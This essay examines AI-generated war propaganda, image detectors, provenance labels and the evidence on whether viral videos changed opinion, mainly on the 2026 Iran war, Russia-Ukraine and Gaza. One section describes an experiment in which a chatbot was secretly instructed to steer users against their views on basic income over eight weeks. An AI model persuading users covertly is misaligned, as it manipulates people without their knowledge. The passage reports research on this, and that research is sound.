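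Chatbots are poor at verifying images. In August 2025, users asked X's chatbot, Grok, about an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old in Gaza City. Grok answered that it showed a Yemeni girl in 2018, and a French member of parliament who had posted the picture faced accusations of spreading disinformation. Chatbots can make this mistake because they produce a likely answer from patterns in their training data, where famous photographs of starving children came from Yemen, and do not necessarily trace where a file came from. In the June 2025 war, DFRLab found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated video of a bombed airport, sometimes within a minute.

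AI detectors are programs trained to tell synthetic images from real ones, and they usually give a probability. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn used two of them on a fake photograph of the Minab funeral. One put the probability of AI at 97 percent and the other rated the picture 3 percent real. These scores match exactly, so the two products may run on the same underlying model and may not be independent evidence. Dawn also found that two photo frames beside different bodies were identical, which is better evidence because any reader can check it.

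Dawn's verdict was right, but the same method can easily go wrong. If a detector is right 95 percent of the time, and 50 of 1,000 wartime pictures are fake, it will flag about 48 fakes and about 48 real pictures, so half the pictures it flags will be real. Someone determined to discredit a photograph can also try one detector after another. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of real pictures, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given real picture is about 23 percent.

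In October 2023 the Israeli government published a photograph of the burned body of a baby killed in the Hamas attack. A free online detector labelled it AI-generated, and the result spread widely. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at Berkeley, examined the picture and found no sign that it was synthetic. False verdicts like this can also discredit real evidence from the stronger side in a war, though Israel had forensic teams, foreign reporters at the scene and allied governments to back it up.

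Unaided people could not tell synthetic media from real media significantly better than by guessing, according to a meta-analysis of many experiments cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026).

### How far provenance has spread

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. Attaching evidence when someone makes the file avoids the guesswork of detection. The main standard, C2PA, adds signed data about the device or program that made an image and about any later edits. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID hide a signal in the image itself.

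Neither proves that a picture shows what its caption claims. Google told Full Fact that a SynthID watermark meant someone had generated or modified the image with AI, but that the company could not tell how or to what degree. A real photograph sharpened with Google's tools could therefore carry the same mark as a fabricated one. In principle, someone could add the mark on purpose to discredit a real photograph.

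Most wartime images have no such record. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't mark their output and most platforms don't show the information when it exists. An audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which LeeYouk summarizes, supports the last point. The researchers uploaded AI files that carried standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled only 61 percent of them and often stripped out the signals. Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts had identified. A missing label is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is real.

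European Union law and a California statute now require AI companies to build hidden markings into what their tools produce. These rules should help people identify pictures made on mainstream commercial services, but they will do less about models that people download and run themselves, because users can often switch off the marking.

Better labelling could also have side effects. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. The increased belief in ordinary photographs would help someone who reposts an old photograph with a false caption.

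Signed photographs could widen the credibility gap between rich and poor witnesses. New high-end phones and professional cameras are the most likely to sign their pictures, and a parent in Minab or Gaza is much less likely to own one than a reporter for a Western agency. If audiences learn to expect a signature, an unsigned picture from a poor place will look more suspicious than it does now. Newsrooms could reduce the harm by continuing to verify unsigned footage using landmarks, shadows and other recordings of the same event.

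### An experiment with American and Chinese labels

All of this assumes that people care who is speaking, but the most direct recent test suggests that in some settings they hardly do. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot over three rounds in April 2026. They told about half the participants that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, and the rest that it was ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese company. Everyone actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against whatever the participant believed. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

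Before the conversation, participants rated the "Chinese" chatbot lower on honesty and good intentions, though not on competence. The label made no reliable difference to how much they changed their minds. On a 100-point scale, the average participant moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages sent to the "Chinese" chatbot disparaged it or where it came from. The analysis excluded people who could not recall the chatbot's name and country, so the result is not due to participants overlooking the label.

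The study is good evidence against a large penalty for foreign origin, but weaker evidence against a small one. A calculation from its published statistics rules out a difference of more than about five points, which is half of the total shift, but a label that cut persuasion by a fifth could have gone unnoticed. The evidence for no difference was also weaker on the surveillance question than on the social media question.

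State media differ from the chatbot in ways that probably matter more. The label named a private company, not a government, and the chatbot argued politely about subjects in which China had no obvious stake. Liu and colleagues note that origin might count for more if the speaker's country stood to gain, as it would in a debate about Taiwan. As in the experiments on political video, participants also could not scroll past its arguments.

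The most important difference, in my view, is between an argument and testimony. 

The experiment tested arguments, and people can weigh the reasons in a case for surveillance without trusting the person who gives them. The dispute over Minab was about testimony. Someone who hears that a missile killed 120 children in a distant city has to rely on the source or on somebody else who has checked.

Two earlier experiments with the Russian broadcaster RT fit this distinction. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that RT's content reduced Americans' support for an active US role in the world, even when they knew that the Russian government paid for it. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross tested an RT video containing election misinformation and found that a label identifying the channel as state-funded reduced the video's effect if viewers noticed the label. Disclosing the source thus weakened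 factual claims more than opinion. Two studies with different designs are weak evidence, but the distinction would explain how Iran's openly Iranian jokes could do well while people disbelieved its photograph of real graves.

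## Whether views become persuasion

In March 2026, pro-Iranian accounts collected more than a billion views while about six in ten Americans told pollsters they disapproved of the war. View counts alone can't establish that Iran's videos turned Americans against their government's policy, and the fourth premise of the equalization argument depends on something like that being true.

### From a screen to a policy

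A video can change what a government does only if someone sees it. The viewer may like, share or comment on it. Whether or not they do, they may come to think differently, and may later vote or protest because of it. Each of these steps needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence on the pro-Iranian posts |
|---|---|---|
| View | A count of distinct people reached | View counts, which include repeat viewing |
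| Engagement | Likes, shares and comments from real people | Platform totals, probably with some fake activity |
| Attitude change | An experiment, or surveys of the same people before and after they watch | National polls, which don't record who watched |
| Political effect | Reason to think a vote or decision would otherwise have gone differently | An election and policy changes that had many other causes |

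Engagement is a poor guide to attitude change because people mostly like and share what they already agree with. An American who had opposed the war from the start could share a dozen Lego-style videos without anyone changing their mind.

A calculation with invented rates illustrates how few viewers might change their minds. Suppose that half of American adults saw at least one of the videos, that 60 percent of those viewers already opposed the war, and that 5 percent of the others came to oppose it. Opposition would then rise by one percentage point (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05). Most national polls have a margin of error of about three points, so they would probably miss it.

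The assumption that half of all adults saw the videos is also generous. If each viewer watched five clips, RRM Canada's 83 million views in March came from fewer than 17 million people. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be about 6 percent of that population, and opposition would have risen by an eighth of a percentage point. The conversion rate could be higher than 5 percent, since about a quarter of Americans had no firm opinion at first. But it would have to be very high, or the audience much larger, for the videos to explain majority opposition nationwide.

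### Iran's image in surveys

Some analysts inferred people's attitudes from online engagement. Aghazadeh based the claim that a state with few resources can "win the propaganda war" on how well the clips did online. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, opens by saying that the United States is losing ground in the contest for "hearts and minds" at home and in the West, but its evidence is reposts, likes and replies. Finding out whether Iran's image improved would require surveys of what people think of Iran.

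The broadest survey to do so is the Democracy Perception Index, which the polling company Nira Data produces for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation. It covered 94,000 people in 98 countries in spring 2026 (Polskie Radio, 2026) and scores each country from −100 to +100. IntelliNews' *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (2026) lists the five lowest, starting from the bottom, as Israel (−24), North Korea, Afghanistan, Iran and the United States (−16). After weeks of viral jokes, Iran was still among the most disliked countries in the world, with a score between −24 and −16.

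A single year's ranking can't show whether Iran's score had risen, and a 98-country average could hide gains in a few places. The American trend is clearer, with a US score of +22 in 2024, −5 in 2025 and −16 in 2026. The US lost 27 of those 38 points by spring 2025, before either war with Iran began. It lost the other 11 in a year that included both wars, but Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) also lists Trump's tariffs, his threats to take Greenland from Denmark and a cut in aid to Ukraine among the strains on relations with Europe.

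The United States thus finished within eight points of Iran, mostly because its own score fell. This fits the idea that cheap video made Iran attractive less well than it fits Brandt's explanation that the stronger state damaged its own position.

Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) provides similar evidence. Majorities viewed the United States favourably in only seven of the 36 countries surveyed, and Trump got mostly poor marks for his handling of Iran. But his marks were also mostly poor on tariffs, Gaza, Greenland and Ukraine, and the Lego videos could hardly have caused that. Some of the lowest ratings of the United States came from Malaysians, Pakistanis, Turks and Palestinians, among whom American policy in the Middle East had been unpopular for decades.

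Americans who disliked the war did not necessarily warm to Iran. In a Fox News poll from the war's first days, 61 percent called Iran a real threat to national security. A week into the war, 48 percent told Quinnipiac University pollsters that the killing of Khamenei and other Iranian leaders was justified, and 43 percent said it was not. By early April, when the Lego-style videos had been circulating for a month, only 17 percent told the pollster YouGov that Iran was winning. These figures come from Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a University of Maryland review of American polling on the war. They also note that pollsters asked very few questions about Iran itself, so the polls can't show how Americans' views of Iran changed from month to month.

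The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 42 percent in 2022 to 53 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in late March 2026, according to Pew data in slides from the Public Diplomacy Council of America (2026). It rose faster between 2022 and 2024, when the war in Gaza began, than between 2024 and 2026, a period that included both wars with Iran.

### American opinion from the first days to November

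Approval of the war was below 40 percent in Reuters/Ipsos polls from the start. The first, taken between 28 February and 1 March, found 27 percent approving of the strikes, 43 percent disapproving and 29 percent unsure. *Has public opinion on the US striking Iran shifted* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reported almost the same result from a second Ipsos poll on 6–9 March.

The later readings in the table come from ABC News' *Most Americans oppose military action in Iran* (2026) and three Pew surveys. The Pew surveys are reported in *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Pew Research Center, 2026), an update two months into the war (Pew Research Center, 2026), and *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (Hartig, 2026). Ipsos asked about the strikes and Pew asked about Trump's handling of them, so the two series are not directly comparable. The last column leaves out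 people who gave no opinion.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Approve | Disapprove | Approve, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 28 Feb–1 March | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| Ipsos | 6–9 March | 29% | 43% | 40% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Mid-March | 37% | 59% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 20–23 March | 35% | 61% | 36% |
| Pew | 16–22 March | 37% | 61% | 38% |
| Pew | Late April | 36% | 62% | 37% |
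| Pew | 28 Sept–4 Oct | 33% | 65% | 34% |

Among people with an opinion in the Ipsos polls, approval hardly changed after the first Lego-style videos. Disapproval rose from 43 to 59 percent in mid-March, just after the videos, but approval also rose by eight points. The unsure group almost vanished, most likely because the later polls no longer gave people an easy way to say they were unsure.

Opposition to the strikes did not grow in the first repeat polls. Between *The Washington Post*'s polls of 1 March and 6–9 March, the share who wanted the strikes to continue rose from 25 to 34 percent, and the share who wanted them to stop fell from 47 to 42 percent. In the Ipsos polls, approval among Republicans rose from 55 to 66 percent.

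A message cannot cause an opinion that people held before they saw it. The first Reuters/Ipsos poll ended six days before Explosive Media switched to Lego figures, and before Iran's embassies had gained most of their new followers. Fakes did appear from the first days, and CSIS reports that, three days before the strikes, Graphika spotted a coordinated campaign warning of the war's cost. But to produce the opposition in the first polls, such posts would have had to reach and convince tens of millions of people almost overnight.

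The videos can therefore explain at most part of the change that came after them, because other causes also contributed. In Pew's surveys, disapproval rose by four points between March and October.

A flat line could still hide a real effect, because opinion might have moved towards the war without the videos, as the *Post*'s figures suggest it was briefly doing. National polls can't rule out this possibility. Researchers could at least have compared how viewers' and non-viewers' opinions changed by recording who had seen the clips and then surveying the same people again.

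The objection applies to the American government's videos too. Despite the impressions the White House claimed, Ramsay and Gallagher found no point at which support rose in response to anything the administration did or said. Past presidents often gained support at the start of a crisis. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Trump's average approval fell from 41 percent just before the war to 39 percent in early April. The stronger state thus got many views but very little visible persuasion, even among its own citizens.

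### Other reasons Americans opposed the war

Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that most people formed their attitudes almost immediately. In CNN's poll from the first two days, 27 percent thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy, and 62 percent wanted Trump to need Congress's approval for further action. A week in, 59 percent told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. People could have formed those opinions from ordinary news reports or from what they already thought of Trump.

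In Ipsos polls, 64 percent of respondents said in early March that Trump had not clearly explained the war's aims, and 69 percent said so in late July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*, which carries a Reuters report. He had spoken at various times of helping Iranians topple their leaders, destroying Iran's missiles and preventing a nuclear weapon. The same report contrasts this war with the invasion of Iraq, which about 70 percent of Americans backed in its early months. Iran's cartoons didn't cause the US government's failure to explain what the war was for.

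Journalists most often cite fuel prices as the explanation. Gasoline cost about $3 a gallon just before the war and just over $4 in late July. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (2026) ranked higher prices above every other worry, with 69 percent of Americans very or extremely concerned. In a May Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent said the war bore a great deal of responsibility for the rise, according to Jewish Virtual Library's poll collection, *American Public Opinion Toward War with Iran*.

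Like the videos, higher fuel prices came too late to explain the first polls, because drivers had barely begun to pay more by then. Higher prices may explain why support gradually fell later. Prices rose because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which depended on missiles, mines and geography rather than generative media. If Iran did move American opinion, it probably did so mostly by closing the strait.

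Approval fell again when the fighting resumed. Ramsay and Gallagher report that Trump's approval rating held steady for months after the April ceasefire and began to drop in late July, after heavier strikes by both sides killed several Americans. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey that found more support for the war than most. Approval of the military action fell from 54 percent in June, when the Lego-style videos had been circulating for about three months, to 45 percent in November.

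Party loyalty also limited how much the videos could change opinion. In Pew's March survey, 90 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic already disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, so jokes about him could hardly raise that share. Newsday reported in June that opinion of his handling of Iran was roughly in line with his overall approval of 37 percent. Many people seem to have answered questions about Iran based on their general opinion of Trump.

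### How the question changes the answer

A pollster's choice of words can shift a result by more than any plausible propaganda campaign could. In November 2026, the Reagan Institute, a conservative foundation's policy arm, asked about "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year", and 45 percent approved. That month, Reuters/Ipsos found that 26 percent approved of the way President Trump was handling Iran, and 25 percent told YouGov it had been right "to go to war in Iran". RealClearPolitics points out that the Reagan question avoids both the word "war" and the president's name. The polls also sampled different groups, which could account for some of the 20-point spread.

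The *Post* changed its poll question within a week. On 1 March, 52 percent opposed "President Trump ordering airstrikes against Iran". On 6–9 March the pollsters asked about the American military campaign without naming him, and 40 percent were opposed. Most of the 12-point drop probably came from the wording rather than from the war gaining support during the week in which Explosive Media's videos took off.

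Approval also doesn't determine what people want next. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) describes the public as divided on the war. In it, 55 percent favoured expanding air and naval operations without ground troops, including 34 percent of those who disapproved of the action so far. In the same month, 71 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that Congress should pass legislation to end the war. These majorities can't both reflect settled policy views, so a shift of a few points on any one question is weak evidence that propaganda worked.

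### When people have to watch

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning who receives it. Several have shown that foreign propaganda and AI-written arguments can change minds, including those that tested GPT-3's articles, DCWeekly's AI rewrites and the chatbot with a Chinese label.

The most relevant test of a rich state's broadcasting is an experiment by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues in 19 countries on six continents. They randomly assigned more than 6,000 people to see videos from Chinese state media, the US government, both, or neither. The Chinese videos presented the Communist Party as a source of growth, stability and competent leadership. They moved the average viewer from slightly preferring the American political model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The American videos were less persuasive.

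That is a large effect for a few minutes of viewing. It shows that China's state media spending produces material that persuades people who watch it, and that the message can be quite conventional. It doesn't show how many people would choose to watch. A weak state could now copy the format at low cost, but it might struggle to find a subject as good, since China's videos advertised real economic growth. Iran had no similar growth to show in 2026, which may be one reason its best-known videos were about Trump.

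### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Most such experiments pay participants to attend to a message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of messages that people were not paid to attend to. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks before randomly assigning 3,160 of them to three groups.

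One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). One open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden campaign shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent. The 1 percent shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

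Much of the difference arose because many people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economics stories and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. Adjusting for these people doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the difference probably arose because passing remarks persuade less. The hidden messages about basic income typically ran to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

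Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The study tested a chatbot on a domestic issue that few Americans feel strongly about, so its numbers don't transfer to Lego-style videos. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarized subjects. A video may also do better than a passing remark, because viewers choose it and it holds their attention for two minutes. But the size of the gap between persuading someone already listening and persuading the public does transfer. Only 0.7 percent of conversations on the study's platform concerned the war in Iran, while it was in the news every day.

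### Russian accounts in 2016

The best study of a real foreign campaign covers an old one, Russia's during the 2016 US election, but it measured exposure and attitudes in the same people, which nobody has done for Iran's videos. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues analyzed nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the election campaign and let researchers see which accounts they followed on Twitter. The researchers used this to estimate how many posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had appeared in each person's feed.

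In the last month of the 2016 US campaign, the Twitter users studied by Eady and colleagues saw an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with about 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Most users saw fewer than four, because 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who least needed persuading to vote for Trump, saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

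The study doesn't rule out a small effect. It covered one platform and left out the emails that Russian intelligence officers stole from Democrats, which made news for weeks. The Russian accounts also hid their origin and mostly posted plain text, while Iran's embassies posted jokes under their own names. But views are likely to be concentrated among a few users wherever people choose whom to follow, so a total of many millions of views may count a small number of devoted fans many times.

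### Success without changing minds

Defenders of the equalization argument could reply that propaganda can work without converting anyone, by influencing what people talk about, encouraging those who already agree, or worrying officials. Salami's case for equalization relied on the first of these.

Solid evidence supports agenda setting. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. They reported in 2017 that coverage of a subject by just a few outlets increased Twitter posts about it by around a fifth on the first day. If small outlets can do that, a video that most of the world's large newsrooms covered probably can too.

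The Lego-style videos got people talking about the videos themselves, but it is harder to say whether they changed what Americans thought the war was about. The shares of Americans worried about fuel prices and ground troops reflected events and a debate already under way. In Ipsos's polls, the proportion who had heard "a lot" about the strikes rose from 29 to 51 percent in the first ten days, while approval went from 27 to 29 percent. At least at that stage, much more attention did not bring a change of opinion.

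The CSIS study best supports the second argument, that Iran can encourage its opponent's critics. Jose Macias and Nico Vacca collected 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious Bluesky accounts between 28 February and 31 March and sorted them by theme. Posts on American and Western divisions, such as those linking the war to the Epstein files, averaged 150 reposts and 470 likes. Posts that presented Israel as the driving force behind the war averaged 54 reposts, and those that praised Iran's strength or showed it as a victim averaged 45. In a statistical comparison, divisive posts drew about 41 percent more reposts than other posts, and pro-Iranian posts drew about 35 percent fewer.

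These results count against the claim that Iran improved its image, since the material about Iran itself spread the least. They are consistent with a smaller success, that the accounts gave Americans who were already angry something else to share.

The study is weaker evidence about Iran's own role. Macias and Vacca chose accounts whose behaviour resembled earlier Iranian operations, and they say that this does not establish a link to the Iranian state. Some of the signs they looked for, such as criticism of Israel and the Trump administration, are common among ordinary Bluesky users. About 42 percent of the posts were written by other people and reposted by the 19 accounts. Some of the most popular may have come from Americans who would have written them anyway.

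The audience was also small. Macias and Vacca estimate that the divisive posts reached about 294,000 users, roughly 0.1% of the American adult population even if all of them were American. The 19 accounts circulated in 15 separate communities with few ties between them, and 11 of them relied heavily on a single account. Encouragement of this kind could still matter if it led people to march, donate or call their representatives, but reposts don't show whether it did.

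In November, Democrats won their largest majorities in Congress since at least 2008, according to *Poll shows most Americans want US-Iran war to end*, another Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post, which attributes the result to high costs and an unpopular war. This is the sort of political outcome the fifth premise describes, and Iran presumably welcomed it. But the war was unpopular before the videos appeared, and nine in ten people in the same poll wanted the new Congress to concentrate on the cost of living.

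Propaganda can also influence officials who believe it is influencing other people. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison gave an example from the Second World War. Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima telling Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. The next day, commanders withdrew the soldiers' unit. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they had evidently affected the white officers. He used the term "third-person effect" for the belief that messages influence other people more than oneself.

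A poor state could benefit from this effect, because it needs only a visible media hit and a nervous opponent. Large view counts would help, as would analysts who interpret them as lost public support. There is little evidence that this happened in 2026. A White House spokeswoman said in July that Trump would not base decisions on "fluid opinion polls", but a spokeswoman would say that whether or not polls influenced him. In cables about Iran's messaging, three American embassies showed some worry, but they asked Washington to respond more forcefully, not to end the war.

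## Other conflicts between unequal sides

Analysts studied Iran's videos because millions of people watched them, while few people write about weak states whose AI cartoons drew few viewers. A reader who knows only Iran's war could therefore easily overestimate how much cheap tools help weak states. Other recent conflicts help correct for this. For each one, I asked which side was richer, what generative media each side used, whose account reached and convinced outsiders, and whether scale, credibility or production quality explains the result.

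### Russia and Ukraine

Russia's economy is about eleven times the size of Ukraine's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia spent $149 billion on its military in 2024 and Ukraine spent $64.7 billion. Ukraine's allies also gave it weapons and money.

The best-known deepfake of the war's first weeks did not help Russia. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. They also changed the caption on the television channel Ukraine 24 to carry the same message. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) describes his head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. Poor production quality was only one reason the video failed. The government had already warned soldiers not to believe such a message, Zelensky quickly answered on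 Instagram, and Meta removed the video. Even a much better fake would have faced a forewarned audience and a president who could deny it on camera.

Ukraine spread synthetic material too. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, recount that in the first days of the invasion people passed off flight simulator footage as a Ukrainian ace, the "Ghost of Kyiv", and that Ukraine's defence ministry tweeted it. In April 2022 the Ukrainian government published an openly fake video of Putin walking through the ruins of Mariupol and describing his army's crimes. Twomey and colleagues also collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war, and found that much of the misinformation in them came from people calling real footage fake. The sample leaves out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, so it is weak evidence about the two countries at war.

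Ukraine lost little trust abroad over the Ghost of Kyiv, probably because it was right about larger matters and had wealthy allies who could prove it. When Russia claimed that Ukrainians had staged the bodies on a street in Bucha after Russian troops left, The New York Times used commercial satellite images to show that the bodies were already there while Russia still held the town. Foreign journalists did something similar for Iran over the Minab school, but on a much narrower question.

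American polls suggest that generative media had little to do with Ukraine's reputation. In spring 2022, 72 percent of Americans had confidence in Zelensky, according to Pew Research Center's *Zelenskyy inspires widespread confidence from U.S. public*. The share fell to 56 percent in 2023 and 48 percent in 2024, then stood at 49 percent in 2025 and 50 percent in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The whole decline came before convincing AI video became cheap, and cheap video did not reverse it. In 2026, 69 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans had confidence in him, so American party politics probably explains much of the change.

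Russia's supporters have used generative media far more than Ukraine's. In November 2025, as Russian forces closed in on Pokrovsk, dozens of AI videos showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering. They drew millions of views before platforms stepped in, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025), which relays AFP's reporting. One man whose face appeared in such clips told DW he had not consented to them.

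Sensity AI counted more than 1,000 synthetic videos with themes tailored to different audiences, according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. Both Sensity AI, which sells deepfake detection, and the Ukrainian government agency that relayed its figure have reasons to stress the threat.

Cheap generative tools did not guarantee good work. AI-generated videos of fake Polish soldiers denouncing Ukraine gained 300,000 views in July 2026, but their makers mistranslated the scripts and got the uniforms wrong, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026).

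These campaigns have not visibly improved Russia's standing in the United States. In spring 2026 at least eight in ten people in each party viewed Russia and Putin negatively, and Pew Research Center found no significant change from a year earlier. These American results are weaker evidence of how the campaigns affected Poles and Ukrainians, whom many of the videos targeted.

Elsewhere, public opinion is more favorable to Russia than Americans might expect. Across 36 countries, a median of 35 percent had confidence in Zelensky and 31 percent in Putin, according to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026). In an earlier Pew survey of 18 countries, which Kyiv Independent reported, only 9 percent had confidence in Putin. Most of those 18 countries were wealthy, while the later survey included many poorer ones, so the 22-point difference does not measure a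 change in opinion.

### Videos of towns that Russia had not captured

In summer 2026, Russian units and pro-war bloggers began posting videos of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian towns. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, identified 35 that were probably generated or altered with AI. Ukraine still controlled most of the places shown at the end of August, according to Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*. The analysts relied partly on commercial detection software, which makes mistakes, but many clips also had visible flaws, such as an oversized soldier who vanished from the picture.

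The software linked the videos to OpenAI's Sora and to Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Russia has its own image models, but censorship limits their use for propaganda. *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) tested Kandinsky, a model from the state-owned bank Sber, in March 2024. Kandinsky blocked every prompt containing the word "Ukraine" and 49 percent of the other war prompts. The American model Midjourney generated images for all of them, including prompts about events that never happened. Kandinsky may have changed since, but Russia was still using foreign video models two years later, despite having its own AI industry.

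ISW's analysts disagree somewhat about who is behind the flag videos. Bern calls them part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Daniel Mealie thinks individual units made them on their own initiative, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Both could be right if officers fake captures to please their superiors and the Kremlin then uses the videos.

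Events in the town of Kostyantynivka fit that explanation. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting at which he greatly exaggerated Russian advances there, and at least four suspect flag videos appeared that day and the next. On 4 July he stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump, according to a Kremlin aide. There is no public evidence that Trump believed him, or that Putin needed the videos to make the claim.

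Russia's own command may have been easier to mislead. In October, field commanders told Putin that they had taken the town of Dobropillia, and he announced its fall, but Ukrainian troops still held their lines there nearly three weeks later. Pro-war Russian bloggers mocked units for crude fakes. In December, the command reportedly dismissed a regiment commander who had presented AI-altered videos as proof of advances, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

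In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russia, the richer side, used generative media more and got more views from it. Ukraine's larger success with foreign audiences came earlier and depended on credibility.

### Israel and Gaza

Israel is far richer than Gaza, which is not a state. The people who spoke for Gaza online were mostly residents with phones and sympathizers abroad, not Hamas, the armed group that governed it. Greater sympathy for Palestinians therefore did not necessarily help Hamas.

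The Gaza war began in October 2023, before convincing AI video existed, and Brookings notes that AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading claims in the war's early days. The most successful AI item of the war was a still image, "All Eyes on Rafah", which was shared 47 million times. Journalists traced it to an ordinary Instagram user in Malaysia.

Within days, Israel's supporters answered with their own AI image, of a Hamas gunman standing over a baby, and asked where people's eyes had been on October 7. People shared it several hundred thousand times before Instagram temporarily took it down. Both images cost almost nothing and circulated on the same platform in the same week, but the earlier one spread perhaps a hundred times as widely, which cheapness and polish cannot explain. The takedown and the violent subject probably limited the Israeli image's spread, but the main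 difference was probably how many people already sympathized with each side.

In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had also spent about $2 million on a covert campaign that used ChatGPT and hundreds of fake accounts to press American lawmakers to support the war. OpenAI and Meta had already exposed the company behind it, Stoic, and found that the campaign attracted little genuine engagement.

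A later contract was public. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, registered with the US Justice Department as working for Israel for $6 million. It promised at least 100 pieces of content a month, 5,000 variations on them and 50 million monthly impressions. The fee was about $1.5 million a month, or three cents an impression, though it also covered other work. At $5,000 of labour per video, Explosive Media's 83 million views in March 2026 cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

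Coordination did not help either side much. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million posts from late 2023 for accounts that acted together and found 11 groups totaling 541 accounts. The accounts these groups promoted generally received little engagement from outside the groups. Of 191 heavily promoted posts, 12 were misleading, and all 12 came from three groups. Most of the other groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Elmas and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a network of more than 25 accounts, many of which listed India as their location, switched between supporting Israel and supporting the Palestinians.

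Footage from the ground did more damage to Israel's account. On 23 March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 rescue and aid workers near Rafah. The army said their vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. Two weeks later The New York Times published a video from the phone of one of the dead medics, which showed marked ambulances with their lights on, and the army changed its account. An AI-generated video could not have done this for the Palestinians, because the footage mattered for being real and for having been checked by a newspaper with a reputation to lose.

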